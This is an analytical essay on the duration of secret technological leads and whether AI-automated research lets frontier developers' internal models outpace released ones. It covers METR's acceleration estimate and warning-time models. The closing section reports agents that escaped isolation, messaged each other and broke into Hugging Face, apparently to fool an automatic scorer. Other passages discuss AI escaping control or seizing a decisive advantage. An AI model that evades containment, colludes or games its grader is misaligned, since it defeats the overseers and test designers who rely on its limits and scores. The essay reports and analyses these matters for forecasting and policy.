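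Hellman and colleagues worked out several of the S-boxes' design rules from the published cipher in 1976, but did not publish the attack behind them. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui, another outsider, developed linear cryptanalysis, which IBM's designers had not fully anticipated. It needs less text than the earlier attack and does not require the attacker to choose that text. Coppersmith recalled that the best defence against it had not been among the IBM team's rules.

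Accounts of the NSA's part in DES conflict. In Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), the NSA official Dickie George said that the agency had strengthened the S-boxes and seen no need to change anything else. But according to a declassified NSA history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. A 64-bit key takes 256 times as many attempts to guess as a 56-bit one. The history is good evidence because it contradicts the agency's public denials. DES was therefore strong against an attack that few people knew about, but the shorter key made it easier to break by trying every key.

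### The collision method in Flame

Secret work is not always ahead of public work. MD5 is a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature based on it covers the fingerprint rather than the file. If a harmless file and a malicious one have the same fingerprint, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. Researchers published the first MD5 collisions, or pairs of inputs with the same fingerprint, in 2004. In 2007, Marc Stevens and colleagues published a more dangerous method, in which the attacker starts with two meaningful files and adds calculated data to each until their fingerprints match.

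In May 2012, security researchers announced the discovery of Flame, spyware that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to obtain a certificate that let Flame pose as a Windows update. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, attributed Flame to the United States and Israel. Stevens, of the Dutch mathematics and computer science institute CWI, expected to find his own collision method in the certificate. He found an unpublished variant instead and concluded that designing it had required "world-class cryptanalysis".

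Later work made the variant look less impressive. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* (2015), Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the method from that one certificate. They estimated that it needed about 2^49.3 runs of MD5's core calculation, or some 40,000 hours on one processor core. The best public method needed 2^44.55, about 27 times fewer. They saw considerable expertise in the attack but no sign of superior techniques.

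Flame's makers apparently forged the certificate in February 2010, eight months after Stevens and colleagues had published free software for such attacks. They kept their variant of the attack secret for at least two years. They may have developed it before anyone outside could do the same, but no public evidence shows whether they had this lead.

### The F-117

The F-117 was the first operational stealth aircraft. A radar station finds an aircraft by sending out radio waves and detecting those that bounce back. The F-117 had flat panels angled to scatter the waves away from the station, and a coating that absorbed much of the rest. It first flew in June 1981, and the first unit was ready for operations in October 1983. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the aircraft until five years after that, in November 1988.

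Keeping the secret took a lot of work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990), the Air Force based the aircraft at a remote airfield in Nevada and delivered each one at night inside a cargo plane. The unit grew to 2,500 military staff and 1,000 civilians. For eight years, pilots and mechanics who lived near Las Vegas flew to the base every week and could not tell their families where they had been. At first, work often began an hour after sunset, so pilots had to learn to fly a single-seat aircraft in the dark.

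The official photograph of the F-117 from 1988 was taken from an angle that hid much of the aircraft's shape. Five months later, Aviation Week obtained a grainy telephoto picture that revealed the full outline, according to the magazine's *From The Archives*. Neither picture ended the American lead, because a rival that knew about the aircraft still had to build one. The F-117 flew 1,271 missions in the 1991 Gulf War without a loss, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed F-117A Nighthawk*. It first saw combat in December 1989, after it had been made public, so it gave the United States no battlefield advantage while it was secret.

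| Secret | Insiders had it | Outsiders matched it | Lead | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | About 6½ years | 1997 |
| Cocks's method, now RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | Nearly 3½ years | 1997 |
| Williamson's key exchange | August 1976 or earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1988–1990 | At least 14–16 years | 1993 |
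| Flame's MD5 variant | February 2010 or earlier | June 2009, with a different method | None shown | 2012 |
| F-117 | October 1983 | Not by 1988 | More than 5 years | 1988 |

### Outsiders who caught up or guessed

Secrecy and expertise did not always keep insiders ahead. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with a secret NSA cipher but let the authorities listen in. With each call, the chip sent a block of data from which the authorities could recover the key. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the prototype he tested. The call would still be encrypted with the NSA's cipher, but the authorities could not decrypt it. Blaze found this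 flaw without knowing the cipher, but he needed a device to experiment on.

The NSA also failed to stop outsiders from publishing their own discoveries. It regarded the Diffie–Hellman technique as classified, though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had found it without access to secret material. In July 1977, an NSA employee wrote to the society that published Hellman's papers and warned that such work might break arms-export laws. Hellman had earlier asked the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. He presented his group's work that October as planned.

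The agency's new director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a law to restrict research on cryptography, but failed to persuade Congress. A voluntary system for reviewing papers before publication lasted about a decade. The NSA had also reviewed and approved the application for a grant that helped pay for Rivest's work on RSA. According to its internal history, which Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

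In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov detected a secret American programme by noticing that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Fission had been a busy subject in those journals, and nobody there had followed up a discovery that he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published in 1940. Flyorov wrote to Stalin about it, but he could not tell from the silence how far the Americans had got, and Soviet spies were already supplying better information. Despite this early detection and espionage during the project, the Soviet Union did not test an atomic bomb until August 1949, four years after the United States tested one in July 1945.

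### Secrets missing from the list

Historians can count only the secrets that have come out, and Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal theirs only when further secrecy would clearly bring no benefit. The record therefore favours leads that had already ended, and the most valuable ones may still be secret. When the NSA released a history of its Cold War work in 2008, the Wall Street Journal joked in its headline that the agency's successes had been redacted (National Security Archive, *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities*, 2008).

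Suppose agencies make ten secret discoveries. Outsiders match five after four years, and the agencies then disclose those five but never the others. The average lead in the historical record would be four years, even though half the leads never ended. Very short leads are probably missing from the record too, since few people write histories of secrets that rivals matched within a month.

How a secret method is used also affects whether it becomes public. Researchers found Flame's method because its makers had put the spyware on other people's computers, where anyone who found it could examine it. A method that an agency used only on intercepted messages in its own building would leave no such trace. The known cases therefore show that leads of several years can go unnoticed, but they are not enough to estimate how often this happens or how long a typical lead lasts.

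### How closely AI developers resemble these cases

Governments funded most of this secret work and did not need to earn the money back. GCHQ lost no revenue by leaving Cocks's method unused for decades. The F-117 programme cost $6.56 billion in total over more than ten years, whereas one startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues thought a frontier AI company needed to raise perhaps $20 billion a year. AI developers are under commercial pressure to release their models, so they would find it much harder to afford keeping one secret for as long as GCHQ kept Cocks's method.

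IBM is a closer match to AI developers because it was a private company that published its cipher while hiding the knowledge behind it. An AI developer can likewise sell a model without explaining how it was trained, or sell one model and keep a better one. A company that needs revenue can't hide everything, but it can still hide its best methods for a long time.

The staff at GCHQ and on the F-117 programme also had stronger reasons to stay silent than AI researchers do, because disclosing classified information is a crime. AI companies rely mostly on employment contracts and loyalty, and their researchers often move to competitors, taking their knowledge of useful training methods with them. Even legal secrecy did not stop rumours about GCHQ, and Shlegeris reports that gossip already travels between AI companies through friends.

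Secrets are also easier to keep when fewer people know them. Coppersmith names ten people who developed DES at IBM, not counting several consultants. A training method known to a similar group might stay secret for years even without a law. A model that thousands of employees use every day is more like the F-117, whose staff needed a remote base and darkness to keep it hidden. Governments could make AI research more like defence work by classifying it, but the NSA's experience in the 1970s suggests that they would find it hard to control work done outside their own programmes.

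Frontier AI has also had several strong competitors from the start, whereas cryptography in the United States was largely the NSA's domain until the 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). George credited DES with creating the outside community that ended this near-monopoly, because it gave researchers a serious cipher to study.

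More competitors should shorten a lead. If m rivals work independently, and each has the same constant chance of making a discovery in any year, then

average wait for the first rival = average wait for one rival / m

If four rivals work independently and each would take twelve years on average to make a discovery, the first of them will make it in three years on average. AI companies are not independent, since they read the same papers and hire each other's staff, but this can also lead them to the same ideas at about the same time.

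Competition does less to inform the public in AI than it did in cryptography. The academics who caught up with GCHQ wanted to publish, so when they ended its lead, everyone else got the method too. An AI company that matches a rival's internal model may keep its own model internal as well, so several companies could be level with each other and all well ahead of the public.

The largest difference from AI is that most of these secrets did not improve while they were kept. Cocks's method was no more powerful in 1977 than in 1973, and knowing it did little to help GCHQ make its next discovery. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman only had to find the same method. If an internal AI model speeds up the research that produces its successor, outsiders have to catch up with technology that keeps advancing while they work.

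None of the historical cases shows what happens then. Differential cryptanalysis comes closest, because an agency that knows one powerful attack can design better ciphers and may find related attacks sooner. Even so, an outsider, Matsui, published the next major attack on DES. Secrecy also cuts insiders off from outside help. Williamson wrote in 1976 that one version of his scheme seemed too good to be true and asked his readers to look for a flaw, but only people cleared to read a secret report could answer him. George said that the NSA later "benefitted greatly" from outsiders' attempts to break DES. An AI company with a secret lead would also give up much of that help, unless its own models could do enough of the research to replace it.

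## Whether automated AI research would widen the gap

Unlike Cocks's encryption method, an unreleased AI model can help to build its successor, so some researchers expect the gap between internal and released models to grow. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A developer's staff can use the strongest models for AI research before anyone else can.
2. These models speed up the developer's research.
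3. When research is faster, the same release lag produces a larger capability gap.
4. The better a model is at research, the more reason the developer has to release it late or never.
5. The gap therefore grows.

Stix and colleagues made a version of this argument in April 2025. They expected a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead is the first to automate its researchers' work and so pulls further ahead. They also thought companies might protect such a lead by cutting back what they offer customers.

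### Speed-up times lag

The capability gap is the rate of progress multiplied by the lag. If AI help makes research advance several times faster, the rate rises by the same factor. Measured against the pace before AI did much of the research,

gap in months of former progress = speed-up × lag

If AI progress becomes 1.5 times as fast and customers get each model three months after a developer's staff, the staff are ahead by progress that would have taken 4.5 months at the old pace. If progress becomes 5 times as fast and the lag is six months, they are ahead by what would have taken 30 months.

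| Speed-up | 1-month lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 5 months | 15 months | 30 months |

The speed-up in this formula is the average over the lag. Suppose a developer holds its models for three months and its research suddenly doubles in speed. Measured in months of progress at the old speed, the gap is three on that day, four a month later and six after three months, when the first results of the faster research reach customers. Then it stops growing, because the released models are now improving twice as fast. The gap keeps growing only if the speed-up keeps rising or the lag lengthens. A developer can also cancel the effect of a doubling in speed by halving its lag.

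By a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, the company's internal lead of 6.9 AECI points in November 2026 equaled just under three months of progress at the recent pace. Before the acceleration, the index rose by about 15 points a year, so the same lead would have equaled more than five months of progress.

### The head start in research

Staff at a leading company almost inevitably get the strongest research model first, because someone has to test it before customers can use it. A company that trails its rivals may not have this head start.

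The head start can be larger in research than in general ability. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, had a much clearer lead on research problems than on the company's general index. Anthropic also filters Fable 5, the version for ordinary customers, to restrict some work on building frontier AI models, so a rival that buys access gets less help with AI research than the model could give.

Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone. Adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that explanation hard to maintain. Outsiders who tracked only released models therefore had weaker evidence that research was speeding up.

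### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up research at a frontier developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR also lists measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

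*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had no hands-on access to the unreleased models and did not ask for it. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for information. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

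The main public evidence is the AECI. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

The estimate depends on how analysts fit the data, and reasonable alternatives gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. It depends partly on when the faster period is assumed to have begun. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it estimated that growth had risen 1.86-fold if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it came with Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later. Few models followed either date, so a single strong one could change the slope a great deal.

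Including models from all developers lowered METR's estimate of the speed-up to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the company's acceleration look larger than it was, or that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the combined figure misleading. A three-month lag equals 4.2 months of progress at the former pace if the speed-up is 1.4, and 5.7 months if it is 1.9.

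Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speed were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

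METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If so, AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. At that rate, Anthropic's lead of just under three months in November would equal about five months of progress at the earlier pace, including about two months added by AI.

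METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the index and dispute the slope, but they cannot check why METR attributed most of the change to AI or why it saw no bottleneck. Those two judgements matter most for whether the gap will keep growing.

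METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, which gives it a reason to be lenient. But its result does not seem to favour Anthropic. METR found that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. A second team with the same access would be a better check on the result than guesses about motives.

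### Anthropic's own estimates

The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa reports that the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also thought the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

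The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet the threshold, overall progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

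In September, Amodei (2026) put the change more strongly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He gave this as one of two reasons for slowing development. That gave him a motive to stress the acceleration, but METR reached a similar conclusion from the company's data.

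Anthropic also began publishing figures on its research process that month. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first measure distinguishes AI-led from human-led work. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the figures and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

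The share of research that AI leads does not measure how fast the research moves. A company could hand AI 90% of its research tasks and still advance at the old pace if the remaining 10% took as long as the whole project did before. AI could also double the speed of research while humans led every project. The share is more useful as an early sign of faster research, because humans cannot delay work they no longer lead.

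Anthropic's third measure, how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, would help show whether the company was putting more of its resources into capabilities. METR had planned to check this division, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Anthropic's own account.

### Writing code faster and discovering faster

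Anthropic's programmers and researchers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Their discoveries need not have grown as much, because coding is only part of research and AI-written code may be longer or worse than the code people used to write. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's effective output under several standard economic models. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

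Workers' own estimates are also unreliable. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. By early 2026, METR (2026) had evidence that newer tools did speed programmers up, but it no longer considered the trial method reliable. Participants in a survey METR (2026) published in May typically thought AI let them work three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These estimates can differ because the extra tasks people finish may be less important.

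In its February Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) judged the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR reported finding such acceleration.

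Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a demanding definition of such a gain. AI help gives a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if it is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without AI. The essay called a gain of that size very unlikely.

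Cotra works in the other direction, from the progress of the models to the productivity of the researchers. A model's capability depends on how much computing power the developer trains it with and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. If the computing grows at its usual rate while overall progress doubles, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast:

required speed-up in methods = 2 + (former growth from computing / former growth from methods)

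Cotra's central estimate is about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to computing having supplied a third to a half of earlier progress. Kaplan wrote in December that recent progress at Anthropic had come mostly from better algorithms, which would put the estimate nearer 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

New methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power. If the two are equally important and the supply of computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times faster to develop methods 2 to 3 times faster. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

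The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumed weights of labour and computing, and METR's trial showed how wrong people can be about their own speed. The objection that producing code is not the same as making discoveries does little to weaken METR's main estimate, which is based on the abilities of finished models rather than on lines of code. The more serious doubt is whether those abilities have also grown twice as fast on work that is hard to grade. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in its November test of public models.

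### Experiments need computing power

A researcher with a tireless assistant still has to wait for experiments to run. If waiting takes up a share w of a project, and AI makes everything else k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If experiments take 30% of a project's time and AI speeds up only the rest of the work, making that work ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 2.7. Making it a hundred times faster raises the factor to only about 3.3, and no amount of AI labour could raise it to 5.

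In Cotra's model, by contrast, better use of labour can always make up for scarce computing. Researchers can choose more promising experiments, run them on smaller models or write more efficient code. If labour and computing are equally important, ten times the labour gives a speed-up of about 3.2, close to the 2.7 above, and a hundred times the labour gives 10. The two models barely differ at today's pace but differ threefold after another tenfold gain in labour, so the question of which is right cannot be settled with current measurements.

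The computing objection is a reason to doubt a fivefold speed-up but not a twofold one, because METR's estimate already includes any time that Anthropic's researchers spend waiting. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which is evidence that the limit is not close, but Anthropic redacted the details. Kaplan still describes computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The speed-up could also fade. New discoveries get harder over time, and companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. If progress doubles in speed, discoveries get harder twice as fast, while the number of researchers grows at the same rate as before. In Cotra's account, AI help has to keep increasing to hold progress at its new speed. If models stopped getting better at research, progress would slow again and the gap would shrink.

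Forecasts of the speed-up have not been reliable so far. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Any estimate of the maximum speed-up is therefore uncertain, even one based on a plausible formula.

### Rivals, leaks and released models

Released models can speed up research everywhere, including at rivals, universities and open-weight developers. This has little effect on the gap between one company's internal models and its own products, which depends on that company's pace and lag. It has a large effect on the company's lead over everyone else. In months of former progress,

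growth of the lead per month = insiders' speed-up − outsiders' speed-up

If insiders work at 2 times the normal speed and outsiders at 1.7 times, the lead grows by 0.3 months each month, or 3.6 months in a year. If both work at 2 times the normal speed, the lead stays the same.

The difference between insiders' and outsiders' speed-ups is probably small while lags are short. Suppose the speed-up from using AI rises steadily from 1x to 2x over a year. By the end of the year, outsiders whose models are three months older would get 1.75x while insiders get 2x. A head start of a few months therefore helps insiders extend their lead, but slowly. The effect would be much stronger if one new model suddenly made research several times faster and its developer kept it internal for a year.

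Access to computing power may separate insiders from outsiders more than access to the model does. A small laboratory with the same model but few chips can't run thousands of copies of it or test the ideas those copies produce. Other frontier developers are the outsiders best placed to keep up, and they have unreleased models of their own. Amodei wrote that AI had begun building the next generation of AI across the industry. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since early 2026, although that may partly reflect a backlog of improvements.

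Ideas also leak between these companies when researchers change jobs, and sometimes a rumour that a method works is enough for others to find it. These leaks should keep any one company from pulling far ahead for long. They help the public less, because the public needs access to a trained model and not just the idea behind it. Leaks would also spread less if automated research produced many small improvements in one company's code, since a departing employee could remember only a fraction of them.

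Open-weight models do not yet show whether automated AI research would widen the gap. On average, they lagged the best closed models by about four months in 2026, slightly more than in late 2025. If released models had sped up everyone equally, the lag in months should have stayed the same while the gap in capability grew. The small increase is weak evidence that the leaders are gaining ground, but export controls and the cost of chips could also explain it.

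### Whether developers will wait longer

In interviews that Field and colleagues published in March 2026, 20 of the 25 participants addressed whether companies would keep research-capable models internal or release them publicly. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, three of them because they thought companies would differ. Of all 25 participants, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

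The interviews show what informed people thought in the summer of 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. University researchers differed sharply from those at frontier companies and were more doubtful about explosive growth. Field and colleagues recruited ten of the 25 participants through their own contacts or other participants' recommendations, so the sample probably overrepresents people who had already thought about the danger. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

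They defined a research-capable system for participants as one that could "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", which allows a partial test of the predictions. If METR is right, Anthropic's models met this definition by 2026, and Anthropic sold most of them, including Fable 5.2. Developers held back Mythos Preview from general release and kept Model 2 internal, but they did not usually keep research-capable models internal. The participants who expected public release have been closer to the truth so far.

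Competition and the need for revenue are among the pressures on developers to release their models. These pressures weaken when no rival has a similar model, or when investors are willing to fund research without sales. They are also weaker for a specialised research model, which few ordinary customers would want. A company could keep such a model internal for years while releasing its general products promptly.

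Seven participants thought governments might intervene to stop companies from keeping research systems to themselves, and one expected the FBI to raid such companies. In June 2026, the US government did the opposite and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government worried about misuse may well prefer that a company keep a dangerous model internal.

A shorter wait before release roughly offset faster research in the one comparison that the known dates allow. At a speed-up of 1.9, the 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 equal about six and a half months of progress at the earlier pace, close to the six months for which OpenAI used GPT-4 internally.

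Developers may find it hard to keep shortening the wait. Some steps before release, such as outside testing or a partner's work to repair security flaws, take a certain number of days however fast the research goes. AI can automate part of this work, and better automated testing might shorten the wait further. But in the order he signed in June, President Trump asked developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. If research became five times faster, a 30-day wait would put the company's staff ahead of the public by what used to be five months of progress, instead of one, even if the company wanted to release the model at once.

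## Whether a decisive advance could come before any outside warning

If research became fast enough, a developer could build a worrying model and then an overwhelming one before customers had used the first. A decisive advance lets whoever controls a model overpower all rivals, or lets the model itself escape human control. An outside warning is evidence that the public or a government can see in time to act on it.

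Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take both kinds of decisive advance seriously. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. AI systems that humans no longer oversee closely might corrupt their successors or break out of the company's computers. Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are co-authors, so some people at the AI companies share their critics' worry.

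### The argument and its hidden premise

If internal models keep speeding up research, each step in capability will take less time, but outsiders may still wait just as long to see it. If the steps become short enough, the decisive model will exist before outsiders have seen the earlier model that would have alarmed them.

The argument depends on outsiders learning what AI can do mainly from released models. That was a fair description in August 2025, when AI Frontiers wrote that policymakers were "flying blind". The US government's testing centre examined models shortly before deployment, and only with the companies' agreement. Stix and colleagues thought nobody could confidently work out the risks of an internal model from public evidence. Chan and colleagues still warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing.

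### Warning time

Suppose that a certain level of capability would alarm outsiders, and that a higher level would be decisive. Let D be the number of months between the two levels at the old pace of research, s the speed-up, and L the delay in months before outsiders see a level that a developer has reached. The developer gets from the first level to the second in D/s months, and outsiders spend the first L of those months unaware. Therefore

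warning time = D/s − L

The table gives the warning time in months if D is 18. A negative number means the decisive model exists before outsiders see the alarming one.

| Speed-up | 1-month delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −4.2 |

The warning disappears once the speed-up, s, reaches D/L, where L is the delay. If D is 18 months and the delay is three months, a speed-up of 2, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026, would leave six months of warning. But 18 months is only an illustration, and nobody has measured D. If D were 6 months, the same speed-up and delay would leave no warning.

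The speed-up would probably not stay constant either. Suppose research runs at 2 times the old pace for the first six months' worth of progress, 4 times for the next six and 8 times for the last six. The three stretches take 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, a total of 5.25, so a three-month delay leaves about two months of warning. Someone who assumed the initial speed would last would have expected six months of warning.

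The amount of warning also depends on when the alarming level comes. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appears. Suppose the pace rose by a constant percentage each month. If the alarming level came at the start of that period, 18 months' worth of progress would take about nine months, which leaves six months of warning. If it came at the end, the same progress would take less than two months, and outsiders would learn too late.

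The delay before release can also change. A developer might shorten it by automating safety tests, or might stop releasing models. If releases stopped, customers would never see the alarming level of capability, and outsiders would have to rely on another source for warning.

A government may also see a danger too late to stop it. If it needs four months to respond, a three-month warning is too short. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them when evidence appears.

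Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. Faster AI research does not proportionally speed up factories, supply chains or physical experiments. If overpowering a rival required a year of building weapons, that year would add to the warning time however fast the research went, provided outsiders could see the construction. A model might not need to build anything, though, to escape from a company's computers. Overpowering rivals also takes a large lead, which a company might never gain if its competitors had similar internal models.

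### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of such an acceleration. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors and uses a series of models called Agents to speed up its research. The table compares what the company has with what the public can see during 2027.

| Month | Best model inside OpenBrain | What the public sees | Speed-up in algorithms |
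|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2, almost as good as the top human research engineers | Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it | 3 |
| March | Agent-3, a better programmer than any human | Agent-1 and the cheaper version | 4 |
| July | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini, less capable than Agent-3 | Between 10 and 25 |
| September | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | Agent-3-mini | 50 |
| October | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini, and a newspaper report about Agent-4 | About 50 |

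These speed-ups apply only to algorithms, which supply about half of normal progress in the scenario. Computing power supplies the rest and keeps growing at its usual rate, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress about five times as fast (s = 5). Agent-3 exists four months before the public gets a smaller version of it (L = 4). With D = 18, the decisive model would arrive about twelve days before outsiders saw the alarming one.

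Yet the public in the story does get warnings. In July, outside evaluators find Agent-3-mini extremely dangerous, and much of Silicon Valley concludes that superintelligence is near. In October, a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo in which researchers warn that Agent-4 may be working against the company. In the version where OpenBrain keeps racing, AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task in December, five months after the first warning and two months after the second.

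People in the story have evidence but do not stop the project. OpenBrain's competitors ask for regulation in July, but the President sides with OpenBrain. After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The government joins a committee to oversee the company, but stopping Agent-4 could give the lead to a Chinese competitor that is only two months behind.

The delay L also differs greatly among outsiders, so a single value would hide the differences between the American government, the British government and the public. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American security officials in February, and the President sees an early Agent-3 by May. Britain's AI institute sees neither model, because OpenBrain had promised to share models before deployment, which it defined as external release.

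The story suggests that an early warning does little good if the people who receive it fear losing a race. It is not evidence that events will happen this way. Its authors chose the dates, called it one of many possible futures, and thought that progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, outsiders saw what an unreleased model had done before they knew the model existed. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity problems, with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face.

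METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. Their main aim was apparently to learn how an automatic scorer would judge their answers so they could fool it.

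OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates in the table. The main intrusion began on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first unauthorised message during training | 60 before |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access | About 6 weeks before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | 5 after |
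| 20 July | OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its responsibility | 10 after |
| 28 July | OpenAI said that the internal model had never been meant for release | 17 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports | 46 after |

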